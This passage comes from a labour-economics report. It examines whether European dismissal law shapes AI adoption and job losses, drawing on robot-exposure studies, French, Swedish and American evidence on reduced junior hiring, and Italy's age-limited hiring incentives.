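| Portugal | 11.5% | 19.6% |
| Greece | below 9.3% | – |

Southern Europe trails the Nordic countries, and Canton's figures show that restructuring costs far more in the south than in northern Europe. But dismissal law does not explain the differences within the south well. Greece loosened its dismissal rules for permanent staff between 2019 and 2025 and still has the lowest rate of the four. Portugal's rate rose by 8.1 points in a single year, and laws seldom change that fast. Spain's rate rose even faster, but the survey may not be fully comparable from year to year, because INE also recorded a fall in paid cloud use from 44.3% to 39.4% of firms.

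A lack of skills is a strong rival explanation for slow AI adoption. In Italy, 58.6% of smaller firms named a lack of in-house skills as a barrier to using AI, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. Surveys like this one can't show how much dismissal law matters, because the EU questionnaire doesn't list it among its eight obstacles. The regressions by Cette and colleagues allow a comparison, and in them computing skills and training were associated with more AI use of every kind, including the first step of using any AI.

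Management matters too. Cette's team found that an increase of one standard deviation in an industry's investment in organisation, mostly in managers' skills, went with an increase of nearly a fifth of a standard deviation in AI use. Research by Bick and colleagues, cited in *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026), attributes most of the gap in workers' AI use between Europe and the United States to the way firms manage their staff. Henseke's own study of about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries complicates the case against worker protection, because it found that in occupations AI could help, workers were more likely to use it if they had a say in decisions at their workplace.

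Firm size could explain part of the southern gap. In *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, Colajanni (2026) found that small and medium-sized firms lag behind large ones in every country examined. But average firm size no longer mattered once Cette's team allowed for country and industry. If Canton is right that dismissal rules mainly restrain large firms, the rules are unlikely to be what keeps a small workshop in Puglia or Thessaly from using AI.

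TUAC (2026), which represents trade unions at the OECD, also disputes that easier dismissal would speed adoption. It argues that higher turnover raises recruitment and training costs and may hinder technologies that depend on experience. Cette and colleagues accept that job protection can encourage the training that AI requires, but their estimates suggest that the costs of rigidity outweigh this benefit where turnover is high.

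### What delay does to workers

Delay let two of the Turin clerks reach retirement in their jobs. It can also help people who lose their jobs. *Too Fast to Adjust* (2026), a paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, models displaced workers who need retraining when places are limited. Suppose a region can retrain 120 clerks a year and AI displaces 1,000. If the job losses are spread over ten years, everyone gets a place on time. If they are spread over four, 520 are still waiting at the end.

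But the wholesaler's competitors may buy the system first and undercut its prices, and it could then lose its customers and close. Suppose it has 60 employees. Buying the system would certainly eliminate four jobs, and closing would eliminate all 60, so waiting leads to higher expected job losses if it raises the risk of closure by more than about seven percentage points. The permanent clerks whom the law protected would also lose their jobs if the business closed.

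No study has yet measured how often this happens with AI, and the evidence for each step is indirect. Colajanni found higher labour productivity where more firms used AI, but productive firms may be quicker to adopt it. There is better evidence that dismissal protection can hurt small firms, though through a different channel. Huerta (2026), in *The Regressive Effects of Worker Protection*, used differences in when American states adopted such protection and found that it reduced small firms' access to credit. Some small firms cut jobs and others closed, while larger firms expanded.

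A study of firms across the OECD found a similar trade-off between job security and the number of jobs. University of Marburg's *New Working Paper* (2026) summarises the study, by Koman, Schaefer, Udoieva-Wagner and Rapp, which uses 164,048 firm-year observations. Where protection became stricter, employment followed output less closely, so a fall in sales led to fewer job losses, but firms employed fewer people overall. This lower employment conflicts with Bentolila and Bertola's prediction that firing costs slightly raise average employment.

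Delay can also increase job losses in a firm that survives. By the time the wholesaler buys an AI system, those on sale will probably do more of a clerk's job than the one it turned down. If the newer system could replace seven clerks instead of four, at the same price, it would save €190,000 a year. Over four years, those savings would cover installation and the dismissal of all seven clerks, at €45,000 each, and leave almost €200,000.

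## Who lost work when robots arrived in protected labour markets?

Thousands of European firms have bought labour-saving machines while strict dismissal rules protected their staff. Industrial robots are the best-documented case. Bachmann, Gonschor and colleagues (2022) report in *The Impact of Robots on Labour Market Transitions in Europe* that the number of robots per thousand workers in Europe quadrupled between 2000 and 2017. Social security records and labour force surveys cover most of that period, so researchers can see who kept a job, who lost one and whom firms stopped hiring.

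### How researchers measure exposure to robots

The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, surveys robot suppliers every year and counts the robots in use by country and industry. It includes only automatic machines that firms can reprogram for different tasks, such as welding or packaging, which excludes lifts and conveyor belts. About 98.5% of robots are in manufacturing.

These counts don't show how many robots each town has. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, therefore estimated exposure for 402 German counties. For each industry, they multiplied its share of a county's jobs in 1994 by the number of robots that the industry added nationwide per thousand workers between 1994 and 2014. They then added up the results:

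county exposure = sum over industries of (share of county jobs × robots added per thousand workers)

Suppose 10% of a county's workers make cars, 20% process food and the rest work in industries without robots. If car makers added 100 robots per thousand workers and food firms added 5, the county's exposure is 0.1 × 100 + 0.2 × 5 = 11. The German average was 4.6, and one county in ten was above 8.5.

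This figure is a prediction based on the assumption that car plants everywhere in Germany bought robots at the same rate. Firms may also buy robots because business is good, which would make robots look better for jobs than they are. To reduce this bias, Dauth's team used only the part of German robot growth that they could predict from robot growth in the same industries in seven other European countries. The other cross-country studies of robots in this section use versions of the same method.

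### Germany's missing factory recruits

Dauth and colleagues began by repeating an American study for Germany. In the original, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that each additional robot per thousand workers lowered the share of Americans in work by 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points between 1990 and 2007, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). In Germany, total employment did not fall. Each robot was associated with 1.7 fewer manufacturing jobs and about two more jobs in other sectors in the same county, mostly in services that firms buy, such as IT, security and cleaning. The manufacturing loss is uncertain, because it was no longer statistically significant at the 5% level when the researchers allowed for shared ups and downs among counties with similar industries.

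They then estimated which groups of workers accounted for the fall in manufacturing employment. The table shows the difference in 2014 manufacturing employment for each additional robot per thousand workers, as a percentage of its 1994 level. The last two columns separate counties in regions with above-median and below-median union membership.

| | All counties | Stronger unions | Weaker unions |
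|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 factory workers still at the same plant | +0.17 | +0.26 | +0.13 |
| 1994 factory workers now at another plant | −0.25 | −0.26 | −0.29 |
| People who started work after 1994 | −0.25 | −0.13 | −0.42 |
| Others (from other sectors, other regions or unemployment) | −0.14 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Total | −0.47 | −0.26 | −0.75 |

Factory workers in counties with many robots were more likely than others to be at the same plant twenty years later, but those who left had a harder time finding another factory job. The 1994 workforce as a whole accounts for a loss of 0.08, and people who started work later account for 0.25, just over half of the total.

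Three-quarters of the extra staff who stayed were in a different occupation by 2014, and on average the new occupations paid better and involved less routine work. Dauth and colleagues suggest that firing costs gave plants a reason to find new work for staff they no longer needed, and that higher output meant there was work to offer.

The study also followed about 720,000 manufacturing workers, aged 22 to 44 in 1994, for twenty years. Workers in industries with many robots (the 75th percentile) spent 171 more days at their original plant than those in industries with few (the 25th percentile). Their total earnings were hardly different, because gains at the original plant offset losses elsewhere. But machine operators lost about 41% of one year's pay over the twenty years.

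Young people may not have been worse off in the end. They gained more work in services than they lost in manufacturing. In counties with more robots, a larger share of them earned degrees and a smaller share completed apprenticeships.

The pattern so far resembles the insider-outsider account, in which protecting insiders pushes losses onto outsiders, but the union figures don't show young people losing most where insiders were strongest. In counties with stronger unions, the rise in staff staying at their original plant, for each additional robot per thousand workers, was twice as large, but the loss among new entrants was only about a third as large. Both estimates for entrants are imprecise, and these counties may differ in other ways. Dismissal law is the same throughout Germany, so the comparison cannot show the law's effect. It does suggest that a plant can protect its existing staff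 without turning away more young applicants.

### The Netherlands and Denmark

Dutch permanent staff have more legal protection than German ones. On the OECD index that Lewandowski and Szymczak (2024) use in *Automation, Trade Unions and Atypical Employment*, the Netherlands scores 3.24 for regular contracts and Germany 2.60. Under the firing-cost model, long-serving Dutch staff should therefore have been at least as safe as their German counterparts.

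*What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2020) links a survey of 35,567 Dutch firms to their workers' records from 2000 to 2016. The researchers measured what firms paid outside specialists for automation, which includes warehouse systems, self-service checkouts and automated customer service as well as robots. Firms tend to spend heavily in a single year, so the researchers identified years when automation's share of costs was at least three times its usual level. They tracked employees with at least three years' service from before that year to after it.

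In the version published in 2025, these employees became more likely to leave, and they lost 9% of one year's earnings over five years, mainly because they worked fewer days. The losses were larger among older workers and in smaller firms, which may have fewer other jobs to offer. Benefits replaced only part of the lost income, and some people retired early. Damiani, Pompei and Kleinknecht (2023), in *Robots, skills and temporary jobs*, note that an earlier version found no significant displacement among staff with shorter service, which is almost the reverse of the German pattern.

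Differences in design may explain part of the contrast between the two studies. Dauth's team compared whole counties over twenty years, while Bessen's team followed the staff of automating firms for five years. But in *Robots and Workers*, Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2023) studied robots specifically and also found that Dutch blue-collar workers in routine jobs had lower earnings and employment, while other workers gained.

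They also found that these blue-collar workers were worse off when competitors adopted robots. *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026) summarises similar evidence from France and Spain, where firms that bought robots grew by taking business from their competitors. The Turin wholesaler risked losing business in the same way by delaying its purchase.

According to Damiani and colleagues, a 2019 study by Humlum found that robots in Denmark shifted labour demand towards technicians, engineers and researchers. The study did not separate existing staff from new recruits, but its results suggest that younger workers gained by moving into these occupations. Damiani and colleagues describe both the Danish and Dutch labour markets as flexible. In the Netherlands, that description fits the rules on temporary contracts, which score only 0.94, much better than it fits the rules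 on permanent ones.

### Did robots push people into temporary jobs?

Robots may affect the contracts workers are offered as well as whether they have a job. Lewandowski and Szymczak studied 13 EU countries, including Greece, Italy and Spain, between 2006 and 2018. They counted people on fixed-term contracts who wanted permanent ones, part-timers who could not find full-time work, and others who wanted more hours. The EU survey they used does not follow the same people from year to year, so they divided each country's workers into 30 groups by age, sex and education. They checked whether unwanted non-standard work grew faster in the groups whose routine jobs were most exposed to robots.

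Estimates that correct for firms' reasons for buying robots show a clear effect only on involuntary fixed-term work, and automation's total contribution was small. Lewandowski and Szymczak put it at one to two percentage points in their abstract, but their country results range from about −0.5 points in Belgium, Germany and Sweden to just over 0.6 in Greece and the Netherlands. Automation explained only about 4% of the differences between countries.

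Robots had less effect in groups where a larger share of people belonged to a union. The estimates imply that the effect disappears once about 21% of a group belongs to a union. At Spain's average membership of 7.6%, almost two-thirds of the effect would remain, and at Italy's 17%, about a fifth. This result is somewhat fragile, since it loses statistical significance if either Sweden or Romania is left out.

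The researchers also replaced union membership with the OECD's dismissal scores. They found no significant role for the rules on permanent contracts, the rules on temporary contracts or the gap between the two.

If dismissal law shifts losses onto outsiders, as the firing-cost model predicts, robots should have added most to unwanted temporary work where the gap between the two scores was widest. The estimate for that gap is close to zero and has the opposite sign, which is a problem for the model.

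Still, the test could easily miss an effect. Each country has only one score for each set of rules, and Romania has none, which leaves 12 countries to compare. Union membership also varies between the 30 groups within each country. Based on the central estimate for permanent contracts, the effect of robots would be nearly twice as large under the Czech rules (3.26) as under the Hungarian ones (1.59), but the margin of error is so wide that there may be no difference. The study also covers only people with jobs, so it misses anyone firms never hired.

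Damiani and colleagues found that the effect of robots on temporary contracts depended on the type of industry. They examined individual workers' contracts in Belgium, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain in 2006, 2010 and 2014. In industries such as car making, where firms innovate mainly by drawing on their own staff's experience, robots made high-skilled workers less likely to have temporary contracts. In industries such as food processing, where firms rely more on outside knowledge, robots made medium- and high-skilled workers more likely to have them. Low-skilled workers saw no significant change in either kind of industry.

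Their explanation is that some workers are easier to replace than others. In one study they cite, food companies needed only a week to train outside recruits in the new digital tasks. Employers can therefore respond differently to the same dismissal law, depending on how much they would lose if an experienced worker left. Damiani's team could not test whether the extra temporary contracts led to permanent jobs.

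Two studies they summarise fit the insider-outsider account better. In an unpublished paper on Spain, Cuccu and Royuela found that workers displaced by robots got new jobs, but often less skilled ones, and more often through temporary agencies. Destefano and colleagues found that firms in Japan that adopted robots dismissed non-regular staff.

### Hiring and job loss across Europe

Bachmann and colleagues studied how robots affected movement between work and unemployment in 16 countries from 1998 to 2017. On average, robots slightly reduced workers' chances of becoming unemployed within a year and slightly increased unemployed people's chances of finding work. The researchers estimate that the growth in robots after 2004 added about a million jobs in total. Both effects were barely noticeable in southern Europe.

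The effect of robots on employment depended on labour costs. In Slovenia, where these costs were average for the sample, one more robot per thousand workers cut a worker's yearly chance of becoming unemployed by 0.12 percentage points, compared with an average chance of about 4%. In Germany, where costs were at least twice as high, the reduction was 0.03 points. In the countries with the highest costs, robots made it harder for unemployed people of every age to find work. Bachmann's team thinks that where wages were low, robots often came with new factories that also hired people.

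Robots made workers over 35 less likely to lose their jobs, particularly where labour costs were low or average. In those countries, the main effect on people aged 15 to 24 was a better chance of being hired, while in high-cost countries their risk of losing a job rose slightly. These results cover a different group from Dauth's finding about young Germans, with which they seem to conflict. Bachmann's team left out people moving into or out of the labour force, so their figures omit school leavers who went straight into a job, or who failed to get one and stayed in education.

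The study also splits each country's employment change into the part due to fewer job losses and the part due to more hiring. Hiring tended to account for more of the change where employment protection was stricter (a correlation of 0.48), which fits the idea that firing costs push firms to adjust employment through hiring rather than firing. But with only 16 countries, the correlation falls just short of statistical significance. Hiring's share also varied widely within southern Europe, from 47% in Portugal to between 13% and 16% in Greece, Italy and Spain. Robots mostly increased employment in this study, so stricter protection was associated with more hiring. Concluding that strict protection would reduce hiring when AI cuts jobs requires assuming that the relationship also holds when employment falls.

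### What carries over to AI

Robot exposure estimates how many machines firms have installed, while AI exposure describes what software could do, whether or not anyone has bought it. High AI exposure is therefore weaker evidence than high robot exposure that a worker has been affected.

The German plants also had twenty years to adjust. Suppose a factory has 100 workers, three of whom retire each year, and needs 30 fewer people. Over twenty years, retirements would more than cover the reduction, and the applicants it didn't hire would lose out. Over two years, only six people would retire, and the factory would have to find other work for the other 24 it no longer needs or let them go. AI is spreading faster than robots did, although changes in the survey may explain part of Spain's one-year jump in use. The German pattern, in which insiders kept their jobs and the young lost factory openings,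 is therefore less likely to recur in offices that reorganise around AI soon after trying it.

Job growth outside manufacturing made up for the factory jobs Germany lost to robots. Nearly all of that growth was in business services, including IT, and more young people went to university. AI exposure is highest in office and professional work, so the jobs and qualifications that helped young Germans avoid the effects of robots could leave the next generation more exposed to AI. Studies of robots can't test this, because robots did little office work.

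The evidence on older office software is more reassuring. Lewandowski and Szymczak found that investment in software and databases had no robust effect on unwanted non-standard work, and Bessen's team found no losses among Dutch workers whose firms invested in computers. In both cases, employees mostly used the technology as a tool. By contrast, in *Firm-Level Automation* (2020), Bessen and colleagues found that employment growth slowed markedly when Dutch firms made large investments in automation services, about as much outside manufacturing as within it. Computers may be the better guide if AI mainly helps clerks work faster, but the Dutch experience with automation is closer if AI answers customers itself. The Dutch workers who lost income after automation included long-serving staff with some of the strongest legal protection in Europe.

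## Who has lost work to AI in Europe so far?

The most detailed European evidence concerns young French people looking for permanent jobs. Economists from the Banque de France, the country's central bank, and the business school HEC Paris tracked how many permanent contracts firms signed and ended between January 2019 and March 2026, across more than 1,500 occupations. In October 2026 Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, reported that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in occupations where generative AI can most easily do the work or help with it. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) and Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* give the changes for people aged 21 to 29 since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT:

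| | Most exposed occupations | Least exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent hires | −28.3% | −7.5% |
| Permanent contracts ending | −23% | −6% |

The hiring gap was 20.8 points for young workers and 3.8 points for an older group. Le Monde Informatique puts the shortfall for the young group at about 75,000 permanent hires a year.

The researchers scored exposure using the list of occupations and skills kept by France Travail, the public employment service. They used a language model to rate how well AI could perform each task, allowing for the expertise, physical presence and human contact the task requires. Word-processing operators, translators, journalists and managers who prepare economic or financial studies scored among the most exposed. According to Loupia (2026), in *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l’IA*, women hold about 63% of the 4.5 million most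 exposed jobs in France but 49.5% of all employee jobs, largely because so many of the most exposed jobs are in accounting, administration and secretarial work.

The researchers also used a survey of firms' self-reported AI use and found no significant difference in total employment between heavy users and other firms. DG Trésor, the French Treasury, notes that lower costs can raise demand and offset the lost tasks, but that effect may be weak in France. In a survey of some 7,000 firms in early 2026, Genre and Parpais found that firms did not expect their selling prices to fall significantly, but did expect AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years.

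### Fewer hires and fewer departures

The drop in hiring overstates the drop in jobs because fewer people also left. Suppose an exposed occupation employs 1,000 people in their twenties on permanent contracts, and that before ChatGPT firms hired 300 of them a year while 300 left. If hiring and departures then fell as they did in France, firms would hire about 215 a year and about 231 would leave. The group would shrink by 16 a year, although firms would hire 85 fewer people. With the same starting numbers, the least exposed occupations would lose about 5 a year.

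Hiring and departures also affect each other. People resign less often when few employers are recruiting, and someone who stays leaves no post to fill. Lower hiring also means fewer departures during the trial period, when a French employer can end a permanent contract quite easily. Graduates find fewer openings whether firms need fewer people or staff no longer want to risk a move, and the French figures cannot show how much each contributes to the fall in hiring.

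The comparison shows AI's effect only if hiring in exposed and less exposed occupations would otherwise have moved in parallel. It also uses exposure to AI rather than actual use. Because it covers only permanent contracts, a firm that gave a beginner a fixed-term contract would look the same as one that hired nobody.

The age pattern also raises a problem for the firing-cost model. Severance pay grows with years of service, and new recruits start with no years of service whether they are 23 or 45. If employers were mainly worried about the cost of dismissing people later, they should have cut hiring by similar amounts at both ages. The much larger gap among the young fits better with AI doing tasks that firms used to give to beginners.

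### The same decline in the United States

American employers can usually dismiss staff without giving a reason and are not legally required to pay severance. If dismissal law were the main reason AI reduces openings for young people, the effect should be much smaller in the United States than in Europe.

Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues, in *Across the Atlantic*, tested this with online résumé data from firms with more than 500 positions, covering January 2021 to October 2025. The final samples contain about 9.5 million job records in the EU and 21.3 million in the United States. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, measured by the tone of news coverage about AI and each task, weighted by the task's share of the working day. They then compared these groups within the same firm in the same month, so a hiring freeze or lost customer that affects the whole firm doesn't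 distort the result.

The table shows employment in October 2025 relative to the least exposed fifth of occupations, after this adjustment.

| | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Entry level, second most exposed fifth | −2.8% | −2.8% |
| Entry level, most exposed fifth | −3.2% | −3.1% |
| Junior level, second most exposed fifth | −5.0% | −5.1% |
| Junior level, most exposed fifth | −4.0% | −5.3% |

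The European declines are no larger than the American ones, which is evidence against the idea that strict rules push more of the loss onto young Europeans. But firms with more than 300 positions in each region appear in both samples, so a multinational's decision to hire fewer juniors everywhere would make the two regions look more alike than their laws alone would. The EU sample also pools countries with very different dismissal rules.

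The EU and the United States differed in some ways above junior level. In the EU, employment of directors grew 2.8% to 4.3% more in the three most exposed groups than in the least exposed one, while in the United States there was no significant difference. Among customer service staff one step above junior level, employment grew in the EU but not significantly in the United States. European firms may be holding on to experienced people, but Bagnoli and colleagues did not test whether dismissal law is the reason. They also caution that their estimates describe how employment changed after AI arrived and do not prove that AI caused the change.

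Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, come closer to measuring AI use itself. They searched the job advertisements of more than 280,000 American firms for roles that involved building generative AI into the firm's work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had advertised at least one such role. These firms made up 3.7% of the total but had about 16% of the jobs in the data.

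Junior employment at these firms followed the same path as at other firms until the end of 2022, then fell, and after six quarters was about 9% lower than at other firms. Senior employment showed no break from its earlier trend. Measured instead from each firm's first such advertisement, junior employment was 8% lower after eight quarters. Slower hiring accounted for most of the fall. Juniors at these firms also became less likely to leave, as they did in France.

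American firms have reasons other than the law to shrink by hiring less. Firing people upsets those who stay, and replacing them later costs money if AI turns out to be less useful than managers hoped. Where juniors change jobs often, a manager can shrink a team quickly by not replacing those who leave. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms may have begun cutting junior recruitment because they expected AI to do the work soon. The firing-cost model makes a similar prediction, based on dismissal law rather than ordinary adjustment costs. Hosseini and Lichtinger could not test their idea directly, and they add that the fall in junior jobs may prove temporary if firms have overestimated what AI will soon be able to do.

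Other American studies disagree about the size of the effect, and some find none. According to the literature review in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford used payroll records to estimate a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations. *L'IA touche particulièrement les postes de débutants*, from the technology site Developpez.com, gives a later Stanford figure of 19% and reports that mass layoffs were not the cause. The same literature review cites a 2025 study by Bharat Chandar, one of Brynjolfsson's co-authors, which found no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations in the official household survey. Developpez.com's *L'IA était censée frapper de plein fouet les jeunes diplômés* describes a newer study that compared trends between groups from 2022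 to 2026. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, and the study found no evidence that firms had cut hiring of new graduates.

Young people's employment can also fall relative to older people's without a drop in the number of young people at work. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares how employment in exposed jobs changed for young and older Americans, relative to other jobs. The gap was −0.127, or about 12%, even though the number of young people in exposed jobs had barely changed.

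### The Nordic countries and Britain

Swedish employers have to report every employee to the authorities each month, which gives researchers a nearly complete picture. Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues, in *Same Storm, Different Boats*, used these reports from 2019 to June 2025 to compare more and less exposed occupations within the same employer. By early 2025, employment in exposed occupations had changed as follows, relative to less exposed ones:

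- down 5.5% at ages 22 to 25
- down 4.9% at ages 26 to 30
- up 1.3% above age 50

The gap was close to zero when ChatGPT appeared and was widening faster by the end of the period. Over the whole period, young women lost 1.6% on average and young men 0.7%. Bagnoli's team found almost the same path for both sexes, so the larger loss for women may be specific to Sweden or may come from differences in how the two studies measure exposure.

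The Swedish study fails the usual statistical check for this kind of comparison, because exposed and less exposed occupations were not moving exactly in parallel before ChatGPT. Lodefalk and colleagues reply that the earlier differences were small and ran in the opposite direction. They also found no effect when they tested July 2022 as a false release date for ChatGPT.

Two studies of neighbouring Finland found no similar effect. Lodefalk and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kauhanen and Rouvinen that applied the same within-firm method and found no displacement. An earlier study, which Bagnoli and colleagues summarise, found only small and statistically insignificant differences in wages and employment during the first two years after ChatGPT's release.

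The best-known Danish study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), also found almost no effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in eleven exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records. Chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations, and the margins of error ruled out effects larger than 1%. However, both measures cover only people who already have jobs, so they would not show whether firms hired fewer beginners.

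In Britain, a 2025 study by Klein Teeselink found that employment fell mainly in junior positions because firms cut hiring, according to Bagnoli's summary.

These results don't vary consistently with the strictness of dismissal law. Young people lost ground in France and Sweden, which protect permanent staff fairly strictly, but also in Britain and the United States, which protect them much less. Denmark, where dismissal is also fairly easy, shows no measurable effect. The same method gave different results for Sweden and Finland, which have much in common, including a tradition of strong unions. Six countries are too few to rule out a role for the law, but the results give no sign that it decides whether young people lose openings.

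### Interest rates, remote work and the hiring boom

ChatGPT was released in November 2022, after central banks had been raising interest rates quickly that year. Higher rates hurt technology firms and other office employers that depend on cheap finance. In Sweden, job advertisements began to fall in April 2022, when the central bank raised its rate, seven months before ChatGPT. Lodefalk and colleagues therefore attribute the overall fall to monetary policy, and only the shift between age groups to AI.

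Hosseini and Lichtinger found no evidence that unexpected changes in interest rates affect juniors at firms that adopted AI more than others, which makes rates an unlikely explanation for the American pattern. Earlier declines in exposed jobs are also evidence against that explanation. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* finds that employment fell for young and older workers alike in those periods, whereas in the recent one the estimate for older workers is positive, though imprecise.

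The post-pandemic hiring boom is harder to rule out as a cause. Firms recruited heavily in 2021 and 2022, and the French figures measure the decline from November 2022. If office employers had hired unusually many beginners by then, a return to normal would look like a sharp fall. Insee (2026), the French statistics office, reports that employment in computer programming has been falling for about two years in both France and the United States, apparently mostly among young entrants, while the sector's output has grown. Weak demand is therefore an unlikely cause, but the pattern is consistent both with AI and with firms that overhired during the boom and whose output has since caught up with their workforce.

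Remote work is another possible cause of the fall in junior hiring. Lambert and Schindler (2026) examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. They argue that it is premature to blame AI for the fall, because the occupations most exposed to AI are largely those that people can do from home. Across detailed occupations, the rankings by AI exposure and by suitability for remote work have a correlation of 0.77. Software developers and management consultants are near the top of both, and electricians and cleaners are near the bottom. One possible mechanism is that employers are less willing to hire beginners whom nobody can train in person.

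The French exposure score could have the same problem, perhaps to a greater degree, because it marks down tasks that require physical presence, so jobs people can do from home tend to score high. A firm-level comparison removes anything that affects a whole firm, but not a change that makes every firm less keen to hire beginners for desk jobs. Hosseini and Lichtinger's comparison between adopters and other firms is less vulnerable to this problem, provided that adopters did not also move to remote work more than their competitors.

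A general slowdown and the growth of self-employment also make the French figures harder to interpret. OFCE's *Le marché du travail à l’épreuve* (2026), a forecast by a Paris research institute, puts net job creation at 275,000 in 2023 but only 16,000 in 2025, when employee jobs fell by 62,000 and self-employed jobs rose by 78,000. The slowdown probably explains much of the 7.5% fall in the least exposed occupations, but it can explain the larger fall in more exposed occupations only if office recruitment is more sensitive to a weak economy. The growth in self-employment could also hide some displacement, because a translator who loses a salaried post and registers as a freelancer still counts as employed.

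The other complication is France's apprenticeship bonuses. In 2020 France introduced large bonuses for employers who took on apprentices, and has since reduced them. An apprentice in an accounts office can do the work of a junior clerk, usually on a fixed-term contract that does not count as a permanent hire. The bonuses could therefore have lowered permanent hiring of young people even if AI had no effect, and cutting them could have changed it again.

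None of these causes explains everything. Interest rates fit the timing but not the split by age in Sweden, and the boom fits programming better than translation. Remote work is the strongest alternative explanation to AI, because it affects nearly the same occupations and came at nearly the same time. AI probably accounts for some of the fall in junior hiring, but nobody has yet convincingly separated its effect from that of remote work in a European country.

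### Southern Europe and newer AI systems

None of these estimates gives separate figures for Italy, Spain, Portugal or Greece. Bagnoli's team includes EU countries as a group but notes that its focus on large firms is a particular limitation for countries such as Italy, where small firms matter more. The measured effects may well be smaller in southern Europe for now, since fewer firms there use AI. Banque de France (2026) found that in euro-area countries where firms had invested more in AI, they also planned to invest more in future, with a correlation of 55%, so the south may stay behind for some time.

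When AI begins to reduce junior work in Italy, a study like the French one could miss much of the effect. If employers let young Italians' fixed-term contracts lapse, a count of permanent hires will not include these losses, and a count of expired contracts will mix them with contracts that ended with the tourist season. The think tank CEPS has begun a project, the *AI Economy Institute (AIEI) Program*, that will use payroll data from the company Acerta for 2021 to 2025 to follow entry-level jobs and test whether European labour institutions soften the effect found in the United States.

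Most of the data also predate the newest AI. The American firm data run to March 2025, the Swedish records to June 2025, the transatlantic comparison to October 2025 and the French figures to March 2026. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, became able to do a skilled person's full day of work and came into wide use only towards the end of this period or later. The studies therefore mostly measure the effects of chatbots and assistants that help people with parts of their jobs.

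This could explain why dismissal law seems to make so little difference. Firms on both sides of the Atlantic have so far shrunk junior teams mainly by leaving posts empty. The law may matter more if AI starts to remove work faster than people leave.

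## What do hiring incentives for the young do to displaced older workers?

Where firms have cut hiring in jobs exposed to AI, young people have usually lost the most openings. Several governments already had hiring incentives for the young, for reasons unrelated to AI. These are tax cuts, contribution cuts or payments to employers who take on a specified kind of worker. An age limit on an incentive makes applicants above it relatively more expensive. A clerk who loses a job to AI at 45 may therefore have to compete with younger people who cost less to hire.

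Italy is a useful case because it relies heavily on these incentives and has changed their age limit several times. Rizza, Raspanti and Albanese report in *Subsidising silence* (2026) that Italy spent 0.21% of GDP a year on employment subsidies between 2009 and 2022, compared with a European average of 0.13%.

### A clerk of 34 and a clerk of 36

Two equally able men, aged 34 and 36, apply for a permanent accounts job in Bologna that pays €24,000 a year before tax. Neither has had regular work for seven months. Italian employers pay social contributions of slightly more than 23% of wages, according to *A firm-level analysis of hiring credits* (Santoni, Patriarca and Scarlato, 2025). At 23%, that adds €5,520, so either man would normally cost the firm €29,520 a year.

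The 2026 rules change that for the younger man. *Circolare n. 55* (2026), a set of instructions from Italy's social security institute (INPS), explains that an employer pays no contributions, apart from a few small levies, on a permanent recruit under 35 who has lacked regular paid work for at least six months. The exemption is worth up to €500 a month and lasts 12 months, or 24 if the recruit has been without regular work for two years. Regular work here means a job of at least six months or enough self-employed income to owe tax, so a few weeks of temping still count as time without regular work.

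The clerk's contributions are €460 a month, so the cap doesn't reduce the saving, though it would at salaries above about €26,000.

| | Aged 34 | Aged 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in the first year | €24,000 | €29,520 |
| Cost over two years, if both have been out of work for seven months | €53,520 | €59,040 |
| Cost over two years, if both have been out of work for two years | €48,000 | €59,040 |

To cost the same in the first year, the older man would have to accept about €19,500, a pay cut of nearly a fifth. The collective agreement for the job may not allow pay that low.

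How much the discount matters depends on how long the employer expects to keep the new clerk. The 12-month exemption saves 19% of the cost of a one-year job, but less than 2% of the cost of a ten-year job. The discount should therefore matter more to employers who have high staff turnover or expect AI to take over the job soon than to those who recruit for the long term.

The applicants would cost the same if they were women, because the decree that created the youth exemption also created one for women of any age who have been out of regular work for at least six months. Senato della Repubblica e Camera dei deputati's *Disposizioni urgenti in materia di salario giusto, di incentivi all'occupazione* (2026), the Italian parliament's notes on the decree, describes this exemption and a third one for the South. The next table shows the most generous exemption for someone without regular work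 for two years. The special zone covers ten regions, including all of the South. The exemptions last up to 24 months unless the table gives another limit.

| | Outside the southern zone | In the southern zone |
|---|---|---|
| Man under 35 | up to €500 a month | up to €650 a month |
| Man of 35 to 49 | none | up to €650 a month, in firms with up to 10 staff |
| Man over 50 | half of contributions, for up to 18 months | as for 35 to 49, or half of contributions in larger firms |
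| Woman of any age | up to €650 a month | up to €800 a month |

The age limit therefore most affects men aged 35 to 49 in central and northern Italy. In the South, it mainly excludes men who have been unemployed for less than two years or who apply to larger firms. The southern scheme for people aged 35 and over is also small. Its budget for 2026 to 2028 is €120 million, enough for about 7,700 recruits at the full amount, while the youth exemption has €497.5 million.

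### Can an employer swap an older worker for a younger one?

An employer cannot easily dismiss a 45-year-old clerk and claim the exemption for a 28-year-old replacement. INPS refuses the exemption to firms that have dismissed workers for economic reasons in the same workplace in the six months before the hire. A firm must also repay the exemption if, in the six months after the hire, it dismisses the recruit or a colleague of the same grade in that workplace for economic reasons.

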